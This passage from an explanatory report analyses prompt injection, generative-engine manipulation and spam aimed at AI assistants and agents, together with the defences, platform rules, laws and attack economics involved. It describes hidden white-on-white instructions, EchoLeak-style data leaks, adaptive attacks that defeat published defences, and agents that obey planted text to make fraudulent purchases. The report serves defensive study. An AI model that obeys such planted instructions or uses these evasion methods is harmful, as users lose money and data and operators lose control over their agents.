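The subtler methods also moved rankings less often, but the list of uses still improved an item's position for 17.5% of queries. On general web pages, the system detected only half of the reasoning attacks. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text, which may have made detection easier, though a larger OpenAI model gave similar judgments. TopCited.ai, a company with which some of the researchers are affiliated, already uses the system.

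In the GEO-BENCH tests, a judge with a differently worded question and a looser threshold flagged 74% of rewrites with added statistics, but only 10% of those with a more authoritative tone and 31% of those that combined several styles. It wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions. Combining it with a list of promotional words raised the false positive rate to 10% and still left the best attack with almost half its gain. A threshold set for 5% false positives on four collections of products flagged 43% of the original descriptions in a fifth. An operator who relies on a published false positive rate could therefore push many honest sellers down the rankings.

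### When the rewritten page is accurate

Li and colleagues studied attacks that change a page's presentation but keep its facts. They tested seven such methods on five models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewriting one of ten candidate pages each time. Without a defence, 50.3% of answers used the rewritten page as a source. With a perplexity filter, the figure was 50.0%. An instruction to be careful with manipulated sources lowered it to 47.0%, partly because GPT-5.5 also made less use of honest material.

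Their defence, GEO Defender, has two parts. A small model, trained on examples to prefer an original page to its rewritten copy, reorders the pages before the main model reads them. The main model also receives a written list of lessons from earlier successes and failures. The defence reduced the rate to 6.2%, and the models used slightly more honest evidence than they did without it. It also worked against four rewriting methods that the researchers had not used to build it.

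However, the measure counts every answer that uses the rewritten page, including some that would have cited the original, since five of the ten pages reached the model. At 6.2%, an accurate page has probably lost citations it deserved. Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than method, and a ranking program cannot detect intent.

Nestaas and colleagues had run into the same difficulty in 2024. Models favour pages whose wording closely matches the question, but matching a page to what people search for is also ordinary good practice in SEO. The researchers thought that flagging overly convincing text might require deciding whether it was true. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* adds that a strict filter may penalise small firms that describe their own products, while a lax one favours whoever can produce the most text.

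### Rare attacks and false alarms

A false positive rate means little without the share of pages that are actually bad. Let $\pi$ be that share, $t$ the share of bad pages that a filter catches and $f$ its false positive rate. For each bad page it catches, the filter flags this many clean ones:

$$\frac{f\,(1-\pi)}{t\,\pi}$$

Khodayari and colleagues found an explicit injection on one host in 87,000 in the Common Crawl sample. A perfect catch rate with 1% false positives would then give

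$$\frac{0.01 \times 86{,}999}{1} \approx 870$$

clean hosts flagged for each bad one. Only about one flag in 870 would be right. To get one false alarm per real injection, the filter could afford to misjudge only one clean host in 87,000.

The same 1% false-positive rate would cause little trouble in email. If 47 of every 100 messages are spam, the filter wrongly flags about one legitimate message for every 89 spam messages it catches. Product listings may lie somewhere between the two. If a tenth of sellers used persuasive manipulation, then in 1,000 listings SCI-Defense would catch about 93 of the 100 manipulated ones and demote about 11 of the 900 honest ones. If only one seller in 1,000 used it, SCI-Defense would demote about 12 honest listings to catch one manipulated listing.

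An assistant that reads 20 pages and discards every flagged one would lose an honest page in about one answer out of five. Most users would never notice, but the page's owner would, since the filter would probably flag the same page every time. A fast filter makes more sense as a first step that sends doubtful pages to a slower check. SCI-Defense records which device triggered each flag, so a seller can at least contest it.

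### Ranking instructions by source

Page filters miss some attacks, so developers also train models to treat instructions differently depending on their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described a ranking in which the developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then anything that a tool or web page returns. They trained a model on examples in which lower-ranked text contradicted higher-ranked text. When a search result contained an instruction, the model learned to answer as if the instruction were not there.

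Training of this kind probably explains much of why current models resist the crude injections on real web pages. Their resistance is weaker when an instruction seems to come from the user, as with the "Summarize with AI" buttons, or when the user has told the model to follow a site's directions.

The model also needs information about where the text sat on the page, and Khodayari and colleagues found that injections are easier to resist when developers keep the page code. An assistant can also delete text that a person would not see, which worked for the hidden comments on GitHub. This is harder on web pages, because a program has to render the page to discover that some letters are white on white. Some hidden text is also useful, as search engines had found. Neither approach affects instructions that appear openly in an article, or false claims.

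### Deciding the steps before reading

CaMeL, a defence that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does not rely on the model to resist malicious instructions. If a user asks an agent to find the plumber's invoice in their email and pay it, one model sees only this request and writes a short program to search the mail for the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model reads the email, but it has no tools and can only return the values the program asks for. An instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox has no effect because the program contains no such step.

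The attacker could still put a false account number in the invoice. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and applies rules that limit what the agent may do with it. A rule might require the user's approval for any payment to an account number that came from an outside email. The model cannot change whether the rule applies.

CaMeL makes agents less flexible. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the agent completed 77% of tasks under CaMeL's guarantees, compared with 84% without the defence. Tasks fail when the agent can't know the steps until it has read the outside text, as when someone asks it to do whatever a colleague's email requests. Research agents are a difficult case because they choose later searches based on earlier results.

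The guarantees cover the agent's actions but not whether the information it relies on is true. Debenedetti and colleagues state, in a passage that Schlichtkrull cites, that attacks with "no consequences on the data flow" are outside the scope of such defences. A shopping agent protected by CaMeL would still correctly extract the false promise of a 90% refund and pass it on as a reason to buy.

### Limits on what the agent may do

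Developers and users can also limit the damage when the earlier defences fail. Willison's "lethal trifecta" implies that an agent that reads mail from strangers and has access to private files should have no way to send data out. Such an agent should also not load images from arbitrary addresses, since this can leak data, as EchoLeak showed.

Narrow permissions work in the same way. An agent that sorts new issues on GitHub needs to read them and add labels, but it does not need a token that can change the code. An agent that browses in a separate browser profile, without the user's logins, cannot open the user's mailbox and so cannot leak its contents. A spending limit caps the loss from a fake licence, although a limit high enough for ordinary shopping would still let a $3 payment through.

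When an agent needs the user's confirmation to spend money, the attacker again depends on $b$, here the probability that the user approves. If users rejected, hypothetically, nine fraudulent requests out of ten, the attacker would need ten times as many agents to earn the same amount as without confirmation. The real rejection rate surely depends on how often the agent asks. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests in a day will probably read the next one less carefully, and settings such as Claude for Chrome's "Act without asking" exist because frequent questions defeat the purpose of having an agent.

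These limits work best against theft, but they do little against a biased recommendation, because the user sees a normal product at a normal price and approves it.

### Attackers who keep trying

Most published tests use fixed attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack until it gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Nimase and colleagues similarly warn that none of their attackers optimised text against their own judge.

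Developers have begun to publish attack success rates for repeated attempts. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests with an automated attacker that adjusted its attempts. No attack succeeded in coding tasks. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of the scenarios. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

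If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have succeeded within ten attempts 86% of the time. The lower figure after 200 attempts suggests that attacks failed in some scenarios however often they were repeated, and succeeded easily in others. The model is several releases old, so the numbers are a poor guide to current products. The gap between coding and screen use matters more, because it shows that a rate measured in one setting does little to predict the rate in another.

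A spammer with a subscription can test text on their own account with an assistant. Lowd and Meek's email spammers needed tens of thousands of test messages to find words that beat a filter, so an attacker who needs only 200 attempts has a much easier task. However, text that works in testing must also work on other people's assistants, which may have different settings, memories and tasks.

Developers do not expect a complete solution. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote of its Atlas browser that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully ‘solved’". A month earlier, Anthropic wrote that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection". Both companies sell agents, so they had little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

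### Checking whether a claim is true

Even a complete solution to injection would not have stopped the articles about the Apollo-9 wristband. Schlichtkrull argues in *Attacks by Content* that agents need to check facts, and that researchers in automated fact-checking have already built most of the parts. In his five-step proposal, the agent first decides which claims are worth checking, since checking everything would be slow and expensive. It then searches for evidence beyond the page that makes the claim, and looks into who published the page. Next it weighs the evidence and decides whether to believe the claim. Finally it tells the user what it rejected and why.

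He also tested how much the results of such checks help. He added a fact-check of the document, a warning about its source, or both to the 60 scenarios he had used to test misleading documents. The table shows results for four of the 19 models.

| Model | Neither | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.0% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
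| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

For all 19 models, the warning about the source helped more than the fact-check. Email filtering moved in the same direction when authentication let filters judge the sender's record as well as the message. But the scenarios were invented, so the models could not have found the evidence themselves. The test measured whether models use a correct check they are given, which is easier than producing one when the web is full of planted pages.

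How well an agent could check a claim depends on the kind of claim. A false airline phone number is easy to test because the airline publishes its own. A shop's claim to have won an award can be compared with the list of winners. Many false stories recur in similar forms, so Schlichtkrull suggests searching databases of existing fact-checks first. A promise to refund 90% of a fare in three days can't be checked against a record, although there may be records about the seller. Praise such as "the most comfortable wristband" is not clearly true or false, and the seeded buying guide could consist entirely of true statements.

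Searching for more evidence can also retrieve more of the attacker's pages. Schlichtkrull cites a method that stops planted passages from hiding the information in honest ones, as long as the agent has read at least one honest passage. The model may still treat the planted ones as true, especially if several seem independent. An agent would therefore have to check whether its sources share an owner or copied from each other, as people do when checking a rumour.

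An agent may find no honest passage in a data void, so it needs a rule for missing evidence. If it accepts claims that nobody has contradicted, it recommends the Apollo-9. If it rejects them, it repeats Claude Sonnet 4.6's mistake of telling users that the genuine product OpenClaw was not real. It can instead report the claim, name who made it and add that nobody else has confirmed it. Four of the eight assistants that repeated the unsupported claim about the earbuds' battery did roughly this, without any special fact-checking system. That may be enough for a reader choosing earbuds, but an agent with permission to pay still has to decide whether to buy.

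## Platform rules, reporting and law

When an assistant checks a claim, it protects only its own user. A rule can stop whoever planted the claim from profiting again, if someone can identify them. Google has the longest experience with such rules because it has policed its search index, which its AI answers draw on, for more than two decades.

### AI answers enter Google's spam policies

Until May 2026, Google defined spam in Search as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its search systems. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports that on May 15 it added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google said it wanted to make clear that its spam policies apply to all of Search, including AI Overviews and its conversational search, AI Mode.

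PPC Land (2026) points out that the change created no new rules. It extended the old ones to text written for a model.

| Existing rule | What it can now cover |
|---|---|
| Hidden text | White-on-white instructions to an assistant |
| Cloaking | A page that gives AI crawlers different text from the one people see |
| Scaled content abuse | Separate pages for every search a model might run on a question |
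| Site reputation | A paid "best of" list on a respected site that had no real part in writing it |
| Scam and fraud | False customer-service numbers for a real company |

The last row applies to the airline numbers that Google had ruled out of scope for its security rewards. Anyone can report such pages as search spam instead, and Google says it uses those reports mainly to improve its detection systems.

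A site that breaks Google's rules may rank lower or disappear from search results, either through automated systems or through a manual action, which is a penalty imposed by a human reviewer. Google can remove more of a site if its owner keeps trying to get around the rules. The penalty also affects Google's AI answers because, according to its guide for website owners, a page must be eligible for ordinary results before the AI features can show it. A company that depends on search traffic therefore risks losing far more than the mention it wanted, while a fraudster using a disposable domain has little to lose.

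### Enforcement since May

Google released four spam updates in 2026, compared with one in 2025.

| Spam update | Rollout | Days since the previous one began |
|---|---|---|
| March | March 24 to 25 | 210 |
| June | June 24 to 26 | 92 |
| August | August 18 to 21 | 55 |
| September | September 24 to October 8 | 37 |

The June spam update was the first since the wording changed. Google called it "a normal spam update", and Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that it did not target link spam or the site reputation policy. Google would not say what share of searches it affected, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted against manipulation of AI answers. Google's systems may take months to recognise that a site has cleaned up.

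The best outside evidence concerns companies that publish lists of the "best" products in their field and put themselves at the top. The consultant Lily Ray drew attention to this tactic in May 2025, when AI Overviews were citing such lists as authorities. In April 2026 a Google spokesperson said the company knew about the lists, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026). By then, some publishers of these lists had lost 30% to 50% of their visibility in ordinary search results within weeks. Search Engine Land quotes Ray's finding that the losses were concentrated in blog and guide sections, some with hundreds of such lists. Google had not confirmed any update that would explain the losses.

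In October, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reported that brands were missing from 83% of the AI answers that cited their self-ranking lists. If that share stayed constant, 100 citations once produced 17 mentions of the brand, and the 62 that remain after the 38% cut produce about 11. A seller who treats every citation as a mention would overestimate the value of the tactic about sixfold.

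Ray works with companies that Google has penalised, so she sees more damage than a random sample would contain. Her later evidence also suggests that AI answers may be following the ordinary search rankings. During Google's general ranking update of November 2026, she charted six sites with folders of near-identical pages, such as one for each telephone area code. Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (2026) reports that the folders fell quickly in search, the sites' main product pages held up, and AI citations of the folders dropped similarly. Google could produce that pattern without a separate detector for manipulation of AI answers.

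Manual actions may also have increased. Some SEO specialists had that impression, according to *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* (Schwartz, 2026), but they hear mostly from penalised sites. Rank-tracking tools were little help that autumn because Google was returning incomplete data to automated searches, according to one tracking company cited in Search Engine Journal's *Google Ends Spam Update, Shares Crawl Timing Ranges* (2026).

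PPC Land expects a long delay before Google can detect planted mentions automatically. Google was still developing automatic detection for its site reputation policy in 2025, a year after announcing the policy. Planted mentions are newer than bought links, so Google has had less time to learn to recognize them.

### A comment on someone else's site

Demoting a page works when the spammer owns it, but a planted comment sits in a thread that other people wrote. That thread may be the best source on a question such as how to cancel a broadband contract, and if Google demotes it, readers lose the honest comments too.

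Google's existing rules for this case deal mostly with links. The "nofollow" tag works on a link in a comment but not on a sentence praising a product, because the model uses the words themselves. The link spam policy likewise covers a review written in return for a free product if it includes a link, but not if it only names the brand. Ray notes in Search Engine Journal's *Prediction* that several companies openly sell paid mentions meant to influence AI answers. She counts these as link spam when they include links that pass ranking credit. For mentions without a link, Google would have to rely on its general sentence about manipulating AI responses.

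In its guide, Google says of "inauthentic mentions" that seeking them "isn't as helpful as it might seem". The passage is advice that appears only in the guide and carries no penalty, though PPC Land treats it as one of the spam policies.

The site reputation policy exempts forums and comment sections, but a separate rule on user-generated spam covers forum posts. In October 2026, Google extended its guidance on that rule to tools that let users publish pages or small apps. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, Google advises these platforms to keep pages out of search if users only meant to share them by link, and to watch for sudden jumps in new pages or a few accounts creating most of them.

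Such monitoring could catch the fraudsters who post thousands of phone numbers a day, but it would miss a single short comment from an account with a normal history, like those in the Cornell Tech simulation.

### The optimisation trade's case

People who sell optimisation object that Google treats its own preferences as rules for everyone. King (2026), in *Google’s Guidance on AI Search is Naive and Self-Serving*, argues that other assistants use different indexes and reward different things. Google tells site owners that they need not divide pages into short passages or write specially for AI systems. King replies that retrieval systems pick passages by numerical similarity to the query, so a passage about one idea usually scores higher than one that mixes three. He adds that internal Google documents leaked in 2024 described ranking signals whose existence the company had denied.

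The experiments partly support him, since shorter paragraphs helped on Perplexity but rewriting gained little in a full search system. King's firm sells this kind of work, and Google has its own interest in keeping site owners focused on Google.

CXL's *Google’s AI search optimization guide is right about the basics* makes the narrower objection that Google's guide lumps faking mentions together with taking part in forums and review sites, which CXL calls distribution. CXL argues that companies have good reason to take part because assistants draw heavily on what third parties write about a brand.

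Promotion is clearly open when an employee answers questions under the company's name, and clearly deceptive when a marketer poses as a customer. Felix Norton, who works in GEO, tested a case in between. He jokingly announced on LinkedIn that he was South Africa's leading expert on the subject. He writes in Daily Maverick that three days later AI Overviews repeated this as fact and cited his post. A human reader would have discounted the boast because Norton was talking about himself, but AI Overviews did not. A ban on fake accounts would not prevent this kind of error, since he posted under his own name and hid nothing.

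### Other assistants, forums and Wikipedia

Microsoft treats GEO as a legitimate trade. Its service for website owners reports which pages Copilot and Bing's AI summaries cite, and the phrases the system used to find them. King praises this openness, but the same data would also show spammers which searches to target. Microsoft's Bing guidelines forbid prompt injection aimed at its language models, and offenders may be demoted or removed.

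The usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic bind their customers, so someone who generates fake reviews with ChatGPT or Claude breaks those policies, but someone who writes the reviews by hand and plants them for the assistants to read has usually not agreed to them. OpenAI tells publishers how to let its crawler in and says that nobody can guarantee a top position. Either company can drop a site from its results, as OpenAI did with the fake shops, but an assistant that relies on another company's search engine depends partly on that company's spam rules.

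That leaves much of the work to the sites where the text appears. In 2025 researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum. Reddit then promised stronger checks that its users are human, though a paid human poster would pass them. Wikipedia has required paid editors to name their employer and client since 2014. In August 2025 its English edition let administrators immediately delete machine-written pages that nobody had reviewed, if they showed signs such as invented references. This protects Wikipedia from careless bulk text, but an editor who knows the subject still has to notice a plausible sentence added to an existing article.

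### Paid placement

Sellers can also buy advertisements beside the answers. Microsoft has shown them in its chat assistant since 2023, and Google sells them in its AI search. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the answers say. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would stay free of advertising. Perplexity began selling sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 but later phased them out because it feared that users would trust its answers less.

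Advertising labels are still changing. In October 2026, an observer quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) found that OpenAI was introducing the heading "This might also interest you" for its advertising section. On its own, that phrase sounds like a suggestion from the assistant. OpenAI was also testing product labels and planned to test a visual ad that appears while ChatGPT generates an image, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Spam Update Done, Penalties Rise, Factcheck AI, Content Quality* (2026).

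Whether advertising draws sellers away from planting posts depends on the price. As a hypothetical example, suppose a sale earns $50, one visitor in 50 buys, and an advertisement costs 80 cents a click. Each visitor is then worth $1, and advertising leaves the seller 20 cents of it. The $14 package of posts that researchers bought in China would pay for itself after 14 visitors, and the seller would keep the full dollar from each later one. Paid clicks also tend to get more expensive as sellers bid against each other, while planted posts cost almost nothing to repeat.

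An established company may still prefer to advertise, because advertisements appear reliably and do not endanger its search ranking. Advertising also lets the operator see who is paying and close the accounts of sellers who cheat. But Google has sold search advertising since 2000 without ending search spam. Labels also make advertisements less effective, as the mock shop showed. If advertising helps assistants reach more shoppers, unlabelled praise in their answers also becomes more valuable.

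### Consumer law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, has had a rule on fake reviews since October 2024. It bans writing, selling or knowingly buying reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product. It also bans companies from running a supposedly independent review site that covers their own products. This would cover a "best of" list on such a site, but it applies less clearly to a list that a company publishes on its own site under its own name.

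Hidden instructions fall under the older general ban on deceptive practices, which covers practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A hidden instruction to recommend a product contains no statement to consumers, so the FTC would have to argue that the seller misled shoppers through the assistant. The fake-review rule does not explicitly cover this kind of deception.

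In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could turn a few words into a detailed review with invented specifics. The resulting order barred Rytr from offering a review generator. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside after concluding that the complaint did not show a violation.

European Union law has banned submitting or commissioning fake consumer reviews since May 2022. It also requires anyone who provides search results to disclose payment for a higher ranking. That duty fits operators that sell places in their assistants' answers, but not cases where an outsider manipulates the answers without paying the operator.

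European law has also weakened one defence against spam. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's site reputation policy under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of the largest platforms. The policy penalises pages that earn publishers money. Since August 30, 2026, Google has exempted the European Economic Area from manual penalties under the policy. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), the exemption followed talks with the Commission. Google warned in the same update that an overly broad reading of the law could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results.

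China's law against unfair competition bans false claims about a product's quality, awards or user reviews. The version in force since October 2025 also bars businesses from organising fake reviews for others. This ban could apply to a GEO provider who publishes invented testimonials for a client, as the Liqing operator did for the wristband. China's 2023 advertising rules require a label on product reviews and "experience sharing" with a purchase link. Like Google's link policy, these rules are less relevant to a planted review that contains no link.

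### Who pays when an agent is tricked

These laws do not address the question raised by the fake $3 licence, where the user did not choose the purchase but did give the agent a way to pay.

American law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person who made it had no authority from the cardholder and the cardholder gained nothing from it. A thief's purchase with a stolen card is clearly unauthorised, but an agent given the card by the user looks more like an authorised buyer who made a bad purchase. The user could still dispute the charge because the licence key was fake, and the merchant's bank would then normally have to return the money. The site also accepted cryptocurrency payments, which banks cannot reverse.

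Almost every American state has adopted a model law under which software agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A seller who obtained a sale through a hidden instruction would have trouble enforcing the contract, because fraud allows the victim to cancel it, but the victim has to find the seller first.

Users might instead seek compensation from the company behind the agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The false information in that case came from the airline's own chatbot and concerned its own fares, whereas an agent's developer could argue that a stranger wrote the false text and that the user had switched off confirmations. The EU's new product liability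 law, which covers software released from December 9, 2026, compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data. It might therefore apply to an agent that deletes a family's photographs, but it doesn't cover a purely financial loss such as the $3 payment.

Payment companies are building better evidence of what users authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, records a user's instruction as a signed "mandate" that merchants and banks can check. If the mandate allows up to $50 for a wristband and the agent buys a software licence, they can see that the agent exceeded it. But if the mandate allows the agent to buy whatever it needs to fix a programming error, buying the fake licence falls within it. Even with a mandate, banks, merchants and developers have to agree, or have a court decide, which of them pays.

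## How spam aimed at agents may develop

Filters, ranking penalties and payment rules all work by changing what a spammer earns or spends. Three decades of email and web search spam show how spammers respond, and much of this evidence should apply to agents because sellers and fraudsters still want the same things. But agents differ from inboxes and search results in how much a spammer can gain from one success and in who notices it.

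### What carries over from email and web search

Attempts to spam AI agents are still cheap. Sending a million spam emails cost about $80 in 2008, and in 2026 researchers bought 13 planted posts for $14. A post costs thousands of times as much as an email, but it stays in place and any number of assistants can read it. At these prices a spammer can tolerate a very low success rate, so spam may remain profitable even if a defence stops most attempts.

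Spammers also copy methods that work. They used white text on a white background for keyword stuffing, and now use it to hide instructions for AI agents. They also ask other people's agents to star a GitHub project, which makes it look more popular, as link farms do for websites. Copying helps defenders too, because nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected came from 54 templates, which a filter could be trained to recognize.

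Most spammers have bought their tools ready-made. Email spammers could rent a botnet and sell for someone else's pharmacy. Ready-made tools now exist for promotion aimed at assistants, such as the Liqing program and free code for "Summarize with AI" buttons. Tools for theft seem less advanced. Google's scan found no sign that attackers were using researchers' methods on a large scale, though the shared templates that Help Net Security reported may be an early sign of such tools.

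A few large companies see most AI assistant traffic, as the big mail providers did with email and Google did with search. OpenAI claimed in 2026 that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. An operator of that size can notice an attack on one user and block it for everyone. But an attacker can reach hundreds of millions of people with one text written for one company's models.

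### Where agents differ

Email spammers had to persuade people to act, and in the Storm experiment only 28 of almost 350 million messages led to an attempted purchase. A language model may simply do what a text asks. People also differ in what fools them, so spammers had to send a message to everybody to reach the one person in ten million it would fool. But everyone who uses a given AI product gets the same model, or one of a few, so text that steers an attacker's own assistant will probably steer many other people's, though their settings and tasks may differ.

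Agents also work out of their users' sight. Email providers learn a lot from recipients who report spam, and Google's 0.3% limit on complaints depends on those reports. When an agent reads the mail, nobody reports spam unless the agent does. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an injection may take effect without any direct input from the user. Developers could replace the missing reports by having agents report suspicious text. In the test with the invented earbuds, three of the nine assistants that read the page warned their user. An operator that collected every such warning might learn about a new attack faster than email providers did, because an agent can report each page it reads.

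A false claim has no technical feature that marks it as false. Much email spam came from a forged sender or an infected machine, or linked to a site already reported. A sentence praising an invented restaurant may come from a real account on a respectable forum and contain only ordinary words. The closest case in email is an advertisement from a correctly authenticated domain, which providers deal with mainly through complaints. People won't complain about the restaurant unless they realise it is fake.

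### The break-even condition for agents

A campaign pays when its income exceeds its cost. If an agent can act without asking, that condition becomes

$$N \times m \times v > C$$

where $N$ is the number of times agents read the text, $m$ is the compliance rate, $v$ is what the spammer earns from each success and $C$ is what the campaign costs. The spammer therefore needs more than $C/(mv)$ readings.

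If agents obey a spammer's instructions 8% of the time, 1,000 readings produce 80 successes. At 0.2%, they produce two, and the spammer would need 40 times as many readings to earn the same income.

Both rates come from the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues. The 8% is for small models reading plain text and the 0.2% is for all 13 models reading raw server responses, so the difference doesn't show compliance falling over time. Neither rate measures purchases. The rate for purchases could be lower, because an agent that has to open a payment tool and enter card details has more points at which it might stop, but it could also be higher, because a fraudster would test the text first.

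The table shows how many readings a spammer needs to recover $14, the price of the planted posts, at different values of $m$ and $v$. The last column assumes that one agent in 100,000 obeys, a rate too low for any of the published tests to measure.

| Earned per success | Example | Readings needed at 8% | At 0.2% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | One extra mention of a brand | 17,500 | 700,000 | 140,000,000 |
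| $3 | A fake software licence | 59 | 2,334 | 466,667 |
| $50 | A commission on a sale | 4 | 140 | 28,000 |
| $500 | A fraudulent bank transfer | 1 | 14 | 2,800 |

The value of a successful attack, $v$, matters as much as the compliance rate. Raising $v$ from $3 to $120 would make up for the fall in compliance from 8% to 0.2%, as would 40 times as many readings. Developers who give agents access to bank accounts therefore raise the attacker's income even if the number of users stays the same.

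Email looks even more favorable to the attacker. At $80 per million messages, if an agent read every message and obeyed 0.2% of them, the spammer would break even when each success was worth four cents. Even if only one message in 100 got past the filter to an agent, the figure would be $4. Storm's pharmacy spam, at the same sending price, needed about $1,000 per sale. These estimates leave out the consequences of getting caught, so they fit a fraudster with disposable accounts better than a company that could lose its search ranking.

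### How many assistants are reading

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users in early December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists the weekly figures that OpenAI has published since launch.

| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users |
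|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

That is a 12-fold rise in about three years. The number of pages that ChatGPT reads has probably grown faster, because each person also asks more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT now handles about 20% as many search-like queries as Google. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained the comparison. OpenAI apparently counts every question that triggers a web search, and an outside estimate based on data from mid-2025 was about 12%.

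Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, but that count includes people who opened it only once in the month. Queries in Google's AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches, according to Kanchwala in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Longer queries are more specific, so more of them may fall into data voids.

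OpenAI also said in 2026 that search use in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year. If use kept tripling every year, it would grow 40-fold in about three years and four months. A spammer's text would be read 40 times as often only if its share of the results stayed the same, and that share would shrink if many more sellers planted text.

Agents that can act for users are the best target for attackers, but far fewer people have used them than have used chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in 2025 to carry out tasks such as buying ingredients for a dinner party. According to The Information, it peaked at four million weekly paying users around its launch, when about 680 million people used ChatGPT each week. Within a few months it had fewer than one million.

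OpenAI is trying again with dots, personal agents that it introduced in September 2026. A dot runs all the time and acts without a prompt, for example by watching the user's email and calendar for changes. Mediasat reports that a dot can sign in to websites with stored passwords if the user allows it. It can also pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which is open only to some subscribers in the United States and asks the user to confirm every payment. In December OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month plan. OpenAI has 100 million paying customers, so at most that many people could have a dot, and probably far fewer use one regularly.

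### Forecasts of more and better attacks

Google expects more and better prompt injections because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attacks are getting cheaper. It says hijacked AI systems used to be bad at following an attacker's instructions.

Better models may not make attacks less profitable. An attack succeeds only if the agent obeys the attacker's instruction and then completes the task. Suppose an older agent obeys 8% of the time and completes a fraudulent purchase in 10% of those cases. The attack then succeeds 0.8% of the time. The success rate is the same for a newer agent that obeys only 1% of the time but completes the purchase in 80% of those cases.

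Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, expect criminals to tailor attacks to each victim. They define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and preparing the attack. Until now criminals have had to choose between attacking many victims and studying a few closely. Spammers sent the same message to millions, while fraudsters who targeted a single company spent weeks studying it. A language model can study each victim cheaply, so an attacker could tailor attacks to many victims.

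To test this, the researchers used about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They had a model read each employee's mail and describe the people that employee wrote to. The model correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. In a simpler search for passwords, a language model found over 600, more than 95% of them correct, while a conventional tool found just over 300, just under 70% of them correct. Running the conventional tool on the whole collection cost $1.50, compared with $60 to $100 for the cheapest language models.

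Reading the whole collection of mail closely enough to find the affair would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 for each of the 150 people, too much to spend on strangers who may have no secrets. But Carlini and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of model performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold over three years. Another fall of that size would cut the $20 to between $2.22 and about two cents.

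The researchers assumed that the criminal already controlled the victim's computer, so their results don't measure attacks on assistants. The cost may matter even less, though, when criminals inject instructions into an assistant. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot picked out the most sensitive information available to it, so the victim's employer paid for that work. Criminals might also start tailoring attacks in languages they have neglected. When the researchers translated part of the test into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in each, while the language model did about as well as in English.

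Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable. They spent $270 having a model inspect 200 little-used browser extensions for security flaws. The model found three serious flaws, but most of its reports were wrong, so the researchers had to check them by hand.

### Reasons to expect a tolerable nuisance

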